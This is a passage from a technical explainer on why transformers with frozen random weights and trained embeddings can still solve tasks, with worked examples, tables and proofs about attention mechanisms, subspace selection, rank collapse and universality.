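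They also recalculated the two measures for many new networks, and neither always separated networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. Gradient symmetricity did considerably better than distance irrelevance, so the evidence that the random transformer is Clock-like depends on the weaker measure. They think both measures mainly show whether a neuron's two waves, one for each input, have the same phase. If so, the random transformer's scores of 0.88 on both measures would describe how its frozen layers line up the two inputs, and wouldn't identify an algorithm.

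### Recall in two steps of attention

For the recall task, Zhong and Andreas show how a random transformer of width 1,024 attends to the sequence a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b. One head in each layer has a clear role.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | 1 | b | 2 | c | 3 | d | 4 | b (query) |
| First layer: attends to | | a | | b | | c | | d | |
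| Second layer: attends to | | | | | | | | | 2 |

This is the same two-step pattern that induction heads show in fully trained networks.

A rough calculation suggests that the embeddings can create this pattern, even though unrelated vectors have attention scores of only about 0.4 in magnitude. For one position out of 60 to receive 99% of the attention, its score must be about 9 higher than the others. In a head with 64 query coordinates, a well-chosen pair of vectors can score about 30 without any change to the weights. If only 60% of each vector's length goes into this match, the score is still about 11.

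The query matrix maps 1,024 coordinates to 64, so many different vectors produce the same query. An embedding can therefore get the right match while also carrying other information.

For the second step, the embeddings have to allow for the scrambling in the first. Position 4 receives the embedding of b after the first layer's frozen value and output matrices have transformed it, and the second layer's key matrix then transforms it again. Training has to find an embedding for the final b whose query matches the resulting key, and do the same for every other marker with the same frozen matrices. Because the final b has a different token from the b in the list, its embedding can specialise in producing the query while the other specialises in producing the key.

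Zhong and Andreas's hand construction for recall follows the same two steps. It needs up to two coordinates for every token in the vocabulary to keep all the markers and values distinct. The construction agrees with what they saw in a random transformer, which makes the explanation of recall the best supported of the four.

The evidence is only the heads' attention pattern in one example. Zhong and Andreas don't report switching off the two heads to see whether the network fails. The first step also seems to need positional information, since each value has to attend to the marker directly before it. But the network scored 98.5% in their earlier test with positional embeddings frozen at random values. Either untrained positional embeddings suffice for this step or the network uses another method. A related experiment, Frozen-QK in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025),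 keeps only the query and key weights random and trains the rest.

### A running count for brackets

Zhong and Andreas's construction for brackets relies on the running total of +1s and −1s, which in a balanced string ends at zero without ever falling below it. Attention computes weighted averages and can't directly add up a total, so the construction uses the running average, which is the total divided by the number of brackets so far. This average has the same sign as the total and is zero exactly when the total is zero.

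In the first layer, every position attends equally to itself and everything before it, which gives it the running average. In the second layer, the last position attends to the position with the lowest average, or the latest such position if there is a tie. The string is balanced if the last position attends to itself and its average is zero.

The two strings below both have three opening and three closing brackets, but only the first is balanced.

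| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced string** | ( | ) | ( | ( | ) | ) |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Running average | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Unbalanced string** | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running average | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first string, the lowest average is 0, at positions 2 and 6. The tie goes to position 6, the last position, so the network answers "balanced". In the second string, the lowest average is −0.33, at position 3. The last position attends to position 3 instead of itself, so the network answers "unbalanced". For a string to be balanced, the average at the last position must also be zero. For example, the averages for the string (() are 1, 1 and 0.33, so the last position has the lowest average even though one bracket is still open.

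To make the search work, the construction gives position $i$ the attention score

$$T\left(-\frac{x_i}{i} + \epsilon i\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the running total. The small number $\epsilon$ breaks ties in favour of later positions, and the large number $T$ makes the attention concentrate on the winner.

A random transformer is unlikely to work exactly like this. In a string of 60 brackets, a single misplaced bracket near the middle lowers the running average by only about 0.03, and $\epsilon$ has to be small enough not to hide that difference. By a rough estimate, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.001 and $T$ at least about 1,000, which produces attention scores of up to about 1,000. In the 64-coordinate head considered above, no choice of embeddings could make the frozen matrices produce scores much above 80.

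The random transformers do solve the task, so they probably use a less exact method, perhaps the prefix sums that work without selective attention. Their attention patterns might not show which method they use. Zhong and Andreas cite a proof by Wen and colleagues that networks can solve a version of this task with almost arbitrary attention patterns, and say their own work confirms it.

### Carrying digits in decimal addition

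The construction for decimal addition avoids handling carries as a separate step. To find a digit of the answer, it takes both numbers up to that column and puts the decimal point just after that column's digit. It then subtracts the part of the answer the network has already written.

For 47 + 85 = 132, the network first writes the 2. For the tens column, the construction computes 4.7 + 8.5 − 0.2 = 13, whose last digit, 3, is the correct tens digit. The total already includes the carry from 7 + 5, because 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.

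In general, if $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ are the digits of the two numbers and the answer, counted from the units, then

$$c_i = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{i} a_j 10^{j-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{i} b_j 10^{j-i} - \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} c_j 10^{j-i}\right) \bmod 10.$$

The first layer computes the three sums. One head averages the digits equally, while another gives each digit slightly more weight than the one before, with the extra weight growing tenfold from column to column. Subtracting one result from the other, with suitable scaling, gives the sum in the formula. In the second layer, the position that predicts the next digit uses the positional embeddings to find the matching column in both numbers and collects their sums. The total is always a whole number from 0 to 19, and a feed-forward layer converts it into the correct digit.

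Zhong and Andreas call this construction "quite crude", and their random transformers can't have learned it as written. It needs one coordinate of the positional embedding to rise from 10 in the first column to 10 billion in the tenth. They trained for 10,000 steps, and each step changes a number by at most roughly the learning rate, 0.001, so a coordinate could change by only about 10 over the whole of training. The random transformers add ten-digit numbers perfectly by some other method, which Zhong and Andreas don't identify.

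## Why does the computation use so few dimensions?

The ring of numbers in the modular addition network occupies two dimensions of a 1,024-dimensional space. Zhong and Andreas found that random transformers also concentrate their activity in a few directions on other tasks. They call this subspace selection, where a subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a few fixed directions. In their account, training steers the embeddings into a subspace where the frozen layers already compute the target function.

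*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* offers a different explanation, rank collapse, in which hidden vectors for different tokens become more alike as they pass through the layers. If that is right, the low dimension is a side effect of stacking random layers, and training the embeddings contributes little to it.

### Directions and neurons

Zhong and Andreas measured the concentration with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A direction's explained variance is its share of the total variation.

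Suppose a network has two coordinates and produces the hidden vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their average is zero, so the total variation is the sum of their squared lengths, which is 40. The diagonal direction, along which both coordinates rise together, accounts for 36 of the 40, or 90%. Each coordinate alone accounts for 20, or 50%.

Zhong and Andreas compared how much of the hidden vector's variation lies in its ten most variable neurons (single coordinates) with how much lies in its top ten directions. If training had picked out a sparse subnetwork, like the pruned networks in lottery ticket research, a few neurons would account for most of the variation. If the network instead worked in a subspace spread across all the neurons, the top ten directions would account for much more than any ten neurons.

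The table gives the median share of the variance in the top ten directions, and the range for the top ten neurons across the same three stages. The networks have width 1,024, except in the memorisation task, where networks of width 128 had to store random pairings.

| Task | Network | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Top ten neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Random | 72.9% | 63.6% | 44.7% | 2.8–3.3% |
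| | Fully trained | 42.0% | 21.5% | 13.8% | 1.6–3.8% |
| Decimal addition | Random | 55.1% | 72.7% | 63.5% | 2.0–3.9% |
| | Fully trained | 45.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 1.7–3.3% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | Random | 31.3% | 30.0% | 21.5% | 1.6–1.8% |
| | Fully trained | 35.5% | 83.5% | 47.7% | 1.5–5.2% |
| Bracket matching | Random | 74.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 3.7–4.9% |
| | Fully trained | 72.0% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 2.9–18.0% |
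| Memorisation | Random | 27.5% | 27.5% | 24.7% | 9.7–9.9% |
| | Fully trained | 15.0% | 25.3% | 23.4% | 10.2–12.2% |

If all the neurons varied equally, any ten of them would account for about 1% of the variance at width 1,024 and 8% at width 128. The random transformers are close to these values, so they don't rely on a few neurons. The clearest sign of sparsity is in a fully trained network on brackets, where ten neurons account for 18.0% of the variance after the second layer.

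Zhong and Andreas don't report the same measurement for untrained embeddings, so it is harder to tell how much of the concentration comes from training. By a rough calculation, the top ten directions among 199 random token vectors would hold about 10% of the variance. If the sample includes both input positions, the share rises to about 40%, because one direction separates the two positions. The random transformer's 72.9% on modular addition is well above both figures, but the fully trained network's 42.0% may be only slightly above the share for untrained embeddings.

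Both the random transformer and the fully trained network work in few dimensions, but which is more concentrated depends on the task and the stage. Modular addition is the only one of the four algorithmic tasks on which the random transformer is more concentrated at every stage. On decimal addition and brackets, it is more concentrated at the embedding, but the fully trained network is more concentrated after the layers. On recall, the fully trained network is more concentrated at both stages, except at width 512, where the random transformer is more concentrated at the embedding (51.3% against 31.4%). A plausible reason for the trained network's greater concentration after the layers on these three tasks is that a trained layer can write its results along a few directions, while a frozen layer scatters them across all the coordinates.

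Zhong and Andreas suggest that random transformers do worse than fully trained ones at memorisation and language modelling because their subspace selection is stronger. The evidence for this is weak for memorisation, where the share of variance in the top directions differs by only one or two percentage points between the two kinds of network after the layers. The gap is larger for language modelling. In networks with four layers and a width of 512, the top ten directions after the last layer hold 31.7% of the variance in the random transformer and 17.6% in the fully trained one.

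Variance is also an imperfect guide to what a network uses. On the recall task, nearly four fifths of the random transformer's variance after the second layer is outside the top ten directions, and some of it may be left over from the random starting values of the embeddings. Weight decay, which reduces the weights during training, would shrink an unused direction by only about 1% over the 10,000 steps. Deleting everything outside the top ten directions would show whether the rest matters, but Zhong and Andreas report no such test.

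### How much width the tasks need

To explain why a small subspace can be enough, Zhong and Andreas define the intermediate complexity of a task as the smallest width at which the intermediate layers of a given kind of network can do it. They compare the hidden vector to working memory, so a task has low intermediate complexity if little information has to be stored at each position.

Zhong and Andreas's hand constructions for the four tasks give upper limits on the width needed. For modular addition, the three Pizzas need a width of at most 6, whatever the modulus. Zhong and Andreas call the widths for brackets and decimal addition constant because these don't grow with string length or the number of digits. The constructions achieve this partly by packing a lot of information into each coordinate.

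The limit for recall is much looser. At two coordinates per token, it is 512 in the experiment, half the network's width, and it is constant only because the vocabulary is fixed. The true requirement must be far lower, since Shinnick and colleagues' pretrained network worked with a width of 16.

Intermediate complexity is calculated as if the weights of the layers could be chosen freely. In a random transformer, the layers' weights are fixed at random values, so the model needs a greater width. At width 16, random transformers failed at modular addition, although a width of 6 is enough in principle.

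### Imitating a random circuit

Zhong and Andreas investigated how much wider a random transformer needs to be by training random transformers to imitate other random networks. The target networks had three layers, two attention heads, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and widths from 4 to 128. The inputs were random sequences of 40 tokens, and the imitator had to reproduce the target's probabilities for the next token.

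An ordinary untrained network would be a poor target because it attends almost evenly to all tokens and its predictions vary little. Zhong and Andreas therefore enlarged the target's random weights. They multiplied the spread of the feed-forward weights by 20 and gave the attention weights a standard deviation of 0.4. They describe the change to the attention weights as a tenfold increase, but 0.4 is 20 times the usual 0.02. They also adjusted the unembedding for the target's width, so that predictions would be about equally uncertain in wide and narrow targets. At every width, the predictions were on average about as uncertain as a uniform choice among 20 tokens.

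Embedding-only training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's probabilities $\tilde p$ and the imitator's probabilities $p$:

$$\min_{E,U}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{y} \tilde p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\tilde p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x;E,F,U)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the target gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the imitator gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. For comparison, a target's own predictions for two different random inputs diverged by 0.8 to 3.3 on average, depending on the target's width.

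The random transformers' error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, and fully trained transformers did much better. Zhong and Andreas conclude that random transformers may be able to learn only computations that fit into a low-dimensional subspace.

A shortage of trainable parameters doesn't obviously explain the failure. A target of width 32 has about 71,000 parameters, while embedding-only training at width 512 can adjust about 545,000. Besides having more dimensions, a wider target also has more feed-forward neurons, and each of its 512 tokens has a longer random vector for the imitator to reproduce. So the experiment shows that larger random circuits are harder to imitate, but not that the number of dimensions is the reason.

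### Rank collapse

Because attention averages vectors, repeating it tends to make them alike. For a network that has only attention layers, *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves an upper bound on the size of what remains of the tokens' vectors after subtracting the single vector that best represents them all. Apart from a factor that depends on the weights, this bound is cubed at every layer, so a bound of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. The process speeds up because tokens that are alike receive similar attention scores, which makes the next round of averaging more even.

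Residual connections, also called skip connections, counteract the collapse because they let each token keep its own vector. In a six-layer simulation in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026), the vectors of 32 tokens kept their full rank of 32 with these connections and fell to rank 1 without them. However, token vectors can become very similar without collapsing completely. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) describes untrained transformers in which all the tokens have nearly the same vector after 12 layers.

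As evidence that this happens in random transformers, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* compares them with MixiT, a transformer whose attention is a fixed random matrix that ignores the input. This matrix was chosen to prevent collapse, and MixiT's other weights are trained. Both kinds of network were trained on Wikipedia text, and the paper measures the covariance between the last-layer vectors of different tokens in the same sequence. A higher covariance is meant to indicate that the tokens are more alike.

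| Layers | Random transformer | MixiT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00218 | 0.00088 |
| 4 | 0.01450 | 0.00260 |
| 8 | 0.02075 | 0.00210 |
| 16 | 0.01946 | 0.00154 |
| 32 | 0.05438 | 0.00104 |

In the random transformer, the covariance is 25 times as high at 32 layers as at 2, although it dips slightly between 8 and 16. In MixiT, it stays low. The paper links the increase to random transformers losing accuracy as they get deeper.

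Covariance also grows when vectors get longer, even if the angles between them stay the same. Research on rank collapse usually avoids this by measuring the cosine of the angle between tokens, which is 1 when they point the same way. The comparison with MixiT is also confounded, because MixiT differs from a random transformer both in its attention and in having trained feed-forward layers. The figures are consistent with collapse in deep random transformers but don't directly imply it, although the paper claims they do.

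### Does collapse explain the two-layer results?

In the random transformers, variance mostly becomes less concentrated with depth, the opposite of what we would expect if rank collapse produced the low dimension. On modular addition, the top ten directions hold 72.9% of the variance at the embedding, 63.6% after the first layer and 44.7% after the second. The share falls between the first and second layers on all four algorithmic tasks, and again on the three that Zhong and Andreas repeated at width 512. In the four-layer language model, the share is also highest at the embedding, at 43.0%, and then stays between 30% and 32%.

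Explained variance and rank collapse also describe different properties of the vectors. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first, so it ignores whatever all the vectors have in common. If the four vectors in the earlier example each gain a third coordinate of 100, they point in almost the same direction, with cosines above 0.99, but the diagonal still accounts for 90% of the variance. Rank collapse makes the token vectors within one sequence alike, while Zhong and Andreas collected vectors from many inputs. Even if each sequence collapsed to a single vector, those vectors could still spread over hundreds of dimensions.

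A different kind of contraction does make vectors from different sequences more alike. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random sequences to untrained transformers and found that the last token's vector pointed in a similar direction whatever the input. They trace this to the feed-forward layers, whose activation function treats positive and negative inputs differently, and to attention, which amplifies the effect. In 12-layer networks based on GPT-2, a single token out of about 50,000 was the top prediction for 5% to 7% of sequences of 1,024 tokens. In networks based on Llama, the design that *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* used, the figure was only 0.07%. Zhong and Andreas used GPT-2's design, so this contraction could affect their networks. But this contraction, too, consists mainly of a shared direction, which subtracting the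 average removes.

Two layers are probably also too few for much collapse in depth. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated how similar tokens become in an untrained network with skip connections, even attention and simplified feed-forward layers. For $n$ unrelated tokens of equal length, their formulas give an average correlation after $L$ layers of

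$$\rho = \frac{2^L-1}{2^L-1+n}.$$

With 60 tokens, the correlation is about 5% after two layers, 20% after four, 81% after eight and over 99% after 16. It becomes large once $2^L$ exceeds the number of tokens, where $L$ is the number of layers.

These numbers may be too low for Zhong and Andreas's networks, because the strength of the skip connections matters as well as the depth. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) shows that the strength needed to prevent collapse depends on the number of layers. In a GPT-2 network, untrained embeddings contribute only about 0.03 to each coordinate. By a rough calculation, the first attention layer adds 0.03 to 0.05 at the end of a 60-token input, and most of that addition is the same at neighbouring positions. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) also proves that even a single random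 attention layer without skip connections collapses its tokens as the input grows very long.

All these results concern untrained networks, and training the embeddings can change the conditions even when the layers stay frozen. Longer embedding vectors strengthen the skip connection, because normalisation limits the size of what the first attention layer adds but not the size of the embedding that bypasses it. Trained embeddings can also make attention uneven. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, attention over 60 tokens stays close to even if the typical size of the scores is below about 2.9. Untrained scores are around 0.4, but the recall task requires one score to exceed the others by about 9. The random transformers that solve recall have to keep up to 30 pairs distinct, so their tokens cannot have collapsed.

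Rank collapse plausibly explains why deep random transformers fail, but it doesn't explain well why successful two-layer networks compute in so few dimensions. Subspace selection explains those networks better because their trained embeddings are already concentrated in a few dimensions.

Zhong and Andreas acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear subspaces, which are flat. A network may arrange its vectors along a curve, and principal component analysis can then overstate how many dimensions it uses. For example, a network that represents numbers on six circles with different spacings needs 12 directions, more than the ten that Zhong and Andreas counted. Yet all its vectors lie on one closed loop, and the number alone determines each vector's position on it.

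## Can theory explain why a random network is enough?

Part of the explanation is linear algebra. Liu and colleagues proved that a wide enough random transformer, given the right embedding, can exactly reproduce any transformer of a certain kind on every input. Only the embedding depends on the network being copied, which they call the target. The rest of the random network, including the unembedding, is the same for every target. They call such a network universal, after the universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape; here the embedding plays the role of the program.

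This is a stronger property than universal approximation, the better-known result that networks of a given type can come close to almost any function. In universal approximation, the network's size and internal weights can depend on the function, whereas here one fixed network has to work for every target and for inputs of any length.

The basic theorem covers attention-only transformers, which have no feed-forward layers, residual connections or layer normalisation. It holds with probability 1 if the random weights come from a continuous distribution, such as the normal distribution. The proof turns the search for an embedding into a set of linear equations.

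### One layer and one head

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each position in the input. Each row has a 1 in the column for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else, so the number of columns, $d_{\text{in}}$, is the size of the vocabulary. A target with a single attention head of dimension $d$ computes

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\big((XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top\big), \qquad T(X) = A\,X\,W_V W_O,$$

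where $A$ is its attention pattern and $T(X)$ contains its output scores. The usual division by $\sqrt d$ is absorbed into the weights.

The random network has width $m$. It first multiplies $X$ by an embedding matrix $E$ with $m$ columns, and then applies its frozen matrices $R_Q$, $R_K$, $R_V$ and $U$:

$$\tilde A = \operatorname{softmax}\big((XER_Q)(XER_K)^\top\big), \qquad \text{output} = \tilde A\,X\,E R_V U.$$

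The two networks agree on every input if

$$E R_Q = W_Q, \qquad E R_K = W_K, \qquad E R_V U = W_V W_O.$$

The first two equations give every token the same query and key as in the target. Both networks therefore apply softmax to the same numbers, so their attention patterns are identical. The third equation makes each token contribute the same amount to the output scores as it does in the target.

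Only $E$ is unknown, so the three conditions form one linear system:

$$E\,\big[\,R_Q \;\; R_K \;\; R_V U\,\big] = \big[\,W_Q \;\; W_K \;\; W_V W_O\,\big].$$

Each row of $E$ is the vector for one token, and the system can be solved one token at a time. A token's vector has $m$ coordinates and must satisfy $d$ equations for its query, $d$ for its key and $d_{\text{in}}$ for its effect on the output. If these equations are independent, a solution exists whenever $m \ge 2d + d_{\text{in}}$. For a head of dimension 28 and a vocabulary of 30 tokens, a width of 86 is enough.

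Frozen weights can make some combinations of query and key impossible, as a small example shows. Suppose the width is 2, the head dimension is 1, and only the query and key matter. If the frozen query weights are (1, 2) and the frozen key weights are (3, 1), then for a token to have a query and key of 5, its coordinates $x$ and $y$ must satisfy $x + 2y = 5$ and $3x + y = 5$. The solution is (1, 2), and any other pair of query and key values would also have a solution. But if the key weights were (2, 4), the key would always be twice the query, so no vector could make both equal to 5.

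Random weights almost never line up like this. At the minimum width, the system fails only if the determinant of the stacked random matrix is zero. This determinant is a polynomial in the random weights, and Liu and colleagues give one set of weights, all 0 or 1, for which it is 1 or −1. The polynomial is therefore not zero everywhere, so the weights that make it zero take up no volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore give a zero determinant with probability 0. Because the determinant doesn't depend on the target, a single draw works for every target.

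The proof thus requires only that the random weights contain no coincidences that would make some combination of queries, keys and outputs unreachable. The weights don't have to resemble a circuit for recall or addition.

### How layers and heads multiply the equations

In a network with two layers, the second layer receives vectors that the first has already mixed across positions. The equations stay linear because attention patterns multiply $X$ from the left, while the weights multiply it from the right. If the first-layer patterns match, the second-layer queries match as long as

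$$E R_V^{1} R_Q^{2} = W_V^{1} W_O^{1} W_Q^{2},$$

where the superscripts number the layers. With one head per layer, each layer adds $2d$ equations per token, so a width of $2Ld + d_{\text{in}}$ is enough for $L$ layers.

In the one-head version of their network of 0s and 1s, Liu and colleagues divide the coordinates of the embedding into consecutive blocks. The first block holds a token's query and key for the first layer, the second holds those for the second layer, and so on, with the output in the last block. The frozen query and key matrices always read the first block. After each layer, the frozen value matrix moves every block forward one place, which puts the next layer's query and key in the first block. The same frozen matrices therefore work in every layer, even when the target's layers all differ. Liu and colleagues prove that a random network that reuses one set of weights in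 every layer is also universal.

Additional heads are much more expensive than additional layers. When the first layer has two heads, its output is the sum of what the two heads produce, and each head has its own attention pattern. A query in the second layer is then a sum of two parts, and the method matches each part separately. In the third layer there are four parts, one for every sequence of earlier heads. Each such sequence is a path through the network, and there are $H^L$ complete paths through $L$ layers of $H$ heads. The width that the proof requires is

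$$N = 2Hd\,\big(1 + H + \dots + H^{L-1}\big) + H^L d_{\text{in}} = \frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d + H^L d_{\text{in}},$$

where the second form applies when $H$ is greater than 1.

Liu and colleagues used this formula to set the width of their networks. Their two-hop network had two heads, three layers, a head dimension of 28 and a vocabulary of 30 tokens, which gives the following count.

| What has to match | Calculation | Equations per token |
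|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys in layer 1 | 2 heads × 56 | 112 |
| Queries and keys in layer 2 | 2 paths × 2 heads × 56 | 224 |
| Queries and keys in layer 3 | 4 paths × 2 heads × 56 | 448 |
| Output scores | 8 paths × 30 tokens | 240 |
| **Total width needed** | | **1,024** |

With one head per layer instead of two, the same calculation gives a width of 198. With two heads per layer, adding a fourth layer and using a head dimension of 30 raises the width to 2,280.

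The embedding at width 1,024 contains 30 × 1,024 = 30,720 numbers, while a target network of this size has 20,160 weights. The embedding, which serves as the program, is therefore larger than the network it describes, and this matters for any claim about where the ability lies.

Exponential growth soon makes the theorem impractical. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, has about 9 trillion paths, and the formula requires an even greater width.

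Liu and colleagues prove that any method that reproduces all the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$. Even in an easy case, where the input and output at each position are single numbers and the universal network is given the correct attention patterns, the network must match one number for each of the $H^L$ paths. The embedding and unembedding have $m$ entries each and affect the output only through the $m^2$ products of one entry from each. If $m^2$ is smaller than $H^L$, there are more numbers to match than adjustable quantities, so the network cannot reproduce some targets.

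For 12 layers of 12 heads, this minimum is about 3 million. For the two-hop network it is only 3, far below the 1,024 that the construction uses. The lower bound doesn't apply to a network that reaches the right answers through different attention patterns. Embedding-only training doesn't require a random transformer to copy another network's attention, so the tasks themselves may need much less width.

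### Which random networks the theorem covers

The random transformers that Zhong and Andreas trained don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, partly because of their shape. In an ordinary transformer, the width equals the number of heads $H$ times the head dimension $d$. The queries and keys of the first layer alone impose $2Hd$ equations on each token's vector, twice as many as it has coordinates. By this formula, an ordinary random transformer is never wide enough to copy targets with the same number and size of heads. Liu and colleagues' two-hop network is wide enough because its heads are unusually narrow, with a combined dimension of 56 in a network of width 1,024.

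Copying may still be possible when this condition fails. Attention depends only on the dot products of queries and keys, so two networks with different queries and keys can have the same attention pattern. Liu and colleagues also trained two-hop networks of the ordinary shape. They take their results for both shapes as evidence that training can find a suitable embedding when the width is large enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an exact copy exists for the ordinary shape.

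The proof extends easily to **residual connections**. A residual connection behaves like an extra head that passes each vector on unchanged, so Liu and colleagues replace $H$ by $H+1$ in the width formula. For the two-hop network, this raises the required width from 1,024 to 2,994. They kept the width at 1,024 in their experiments, so the networks with residual connections were narrower than the proof requires, but they still did better than those without.

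**Feed-forward layers** are covered only if they are gated. A gated layer computes

$$\big[\sigma(XW_g)\odot XW_u\big]W_d,$$

where $\sigma$ is a curved function and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The second factor, $XW_u$, doesn't pass through the curved function, so the embedding can use it to scale each neuron's output up or down. This compensates for the fact that the output matrix $W_d$ is frozen. An ordinary feed-forward layer, such as the ones in GPT-2 that Zhong and Andreas used, sends everything through the curved function and leaves no such adjustable factor.

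Including gated layers makes the required width enormous. Several frozen neurons have to stand in for each neuron of the target, and the width grows roughly as $(2Hr)^L$, where $r$ is the number of neurons in each of the target's feed-forward layers. If the two-hop network had 120 neurons per layer, the formula would give a width of about 3.3 billion. In the approximation theorem for Frozen-QK, the feed-forward layers are trained rather than frozen.

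The argument fails for networks with layer normalisation, which divides each vector by the spread of its coordinates, because moving the tokens into a wider space changes that spread. Liu and colleagues also show that exact copying is impossible when normalisation comes after each layer's computation and the target has a learned scale. The target's scores can grow without bound as its learned scale increases, while the random network's frozen normalisation and unembedding keep its scores within fixed limits. Training the unembedding as well, as both groups did in their experiments, would remove this limit but would not repair the rest of the proof.

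### Why an embedding can exist and still be hard to find

A solution can exist mathematically but be useless on a computer because of rounding errors. If the frozen key weights in the miniature example were (2, 4.001) instead of (2, 4), the equations would have the solution (10,005, −5,000). The network would have to get a key of 5 by subtracting one number of about 20,000 from another, and a small rounding error in either would swamp the result. The condition number of a matrix measures how badly it can magnify such errors. Liu and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't limit the condition number for random weights, since a solution that exists with probability 1 may still need extreme precision. Their hand-built network avoids the problem because its weights are all 0 or 1.

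Gradient descent also has to find the embedding, and this seems to be the greater obstacle. On three hops, the random attention-only network had exactly the width the formula requires, so some embedding would let it reproduce the nearly perfect answers of the fully trained network with the same heads and layers. But with only the embedding trained, it got about a third of the answers right. Poor conditioning can't be the whole reason, because the hand-built network scored only 39.2%.

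The equations are easy to solve given a network that already does the task, because its weights appear on the right-hand side. Embedding-only training uses only questions and answers. It must reach a good embedding in small steps, each of which changes the queries, keys and values in every layer at once. Computing the embedding directly from the trained three-hop network would separate the two difficulties, but Liu and colleagues report only embeddings found by training.

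The theorem therefore covers only random networks that learn the lookup tasks poorly, because those that learn them well have layer normalisation, which the theorem doesn't cover. It shows that freezing random attention weights need not reduce a network's expressive power, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds in the networks of Zhong and Andreas.

### Prompting a single random layer

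A network can also receive its program through a prompt. A soft prompt is a list of vectors placed before the input. These vectors can take any values because they don't have to correspond to tokens. Unlike training the embeddings, which changes how the network represents every token, adding a soft prompt leaves the input unchanged and gives the network more positions to attend to.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a suitable soft prompt can make one random attention head approximate any reasonably smooth function $f$. The input is a single point $x$ with a few coordinates, and the output is a number close to $f(x)$. The same fixed random weights work for all such functions.

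Their prompt makes the head imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a method from the 1960s for estimating a function from examples. Given points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with known values $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it predicts a weighted average of the values, in which nearby points count most:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\; y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}.$$

The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Suppose $h$ is 0.5, and the value is 10 at $x = 1$ and 20 at $x = 2$. For $x = 1.2$, the two points have weights of about 0.92 and 0.28, and the estimate is about 12.3.

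Attention already computes a weighted average whose weights are exponentials divided by their sum. It remains to make the attention scores equal the exponents in the estimator. Each exponent expands into

$$-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}.$$

The first term is the same for every example, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. The rest is a multiple of $x$ plus a constant, and a frozen attention head can assign a score of this form to a prompt vector.

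Hsu and Lai first keep the embedding and the readout simple and make only the attention weights random. The embedding consists of the coordinates of $x$, a 1 and a string of zeros. Let $W$ be the product of the frozen query and key matrices, including the usual scaling. Its first $d_{\text{in}}$ rows multiply the coordinates of $x$, and its next row, $w_b$, multiplies the 1. Let $w_V$ be the column of the value matrix that produces the output. The prompt vector $p_i$ for example $i$ then has to satisfy

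$$W_{1:d_{\text{in}}}\,p_i = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad w_b\,p_i = -\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2} + \beta, \qquad w_V\cdot p_i = y_i.$$

These are $d_{\text{in}} + 2$ linear equations. For points in three-dimensional space, each prompt vector must satisfy five equations, and in Hsu and Lai's main experiments it had 256 coordinates. As in Liu and colleagues' theorem, random weights make the equations solvable with probability 1. Hsu and Lai extend the result to networks whose embedding and readout are random too.

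The input attends to itself as well as to the prompt, which adds a term that the estimator lacks. Adding $\beta$ to every prompt vector's score multiplies that vector's weight by $e^\beta$ relative to the input's own weight, so a large $\beta$ makes the extra term negligible.

### What the prompt costs

The average squared error shrinks with the number of examples $n$ at a rate of

$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + d_X)},$$

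apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_X$ is the number of dimensions in which the points can really vary, which is 2 for points on the surface of a sphere. The exponent $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures smoothness: the function changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to the power $\alpha$. Apart from the logarithms, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions when the examples are noisy.

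With $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes about four times as many examples on the two-dimensional surface of a sphere, and about 64 times as many in ten dimensions. The extra examples are needed because the problem is difficult, not because the weights are random, so a trained network would need them too.

Each example needs its own prompt vector, and the vectors get longer as their number grows. If only the attention weights are random, the bound on their length grows as

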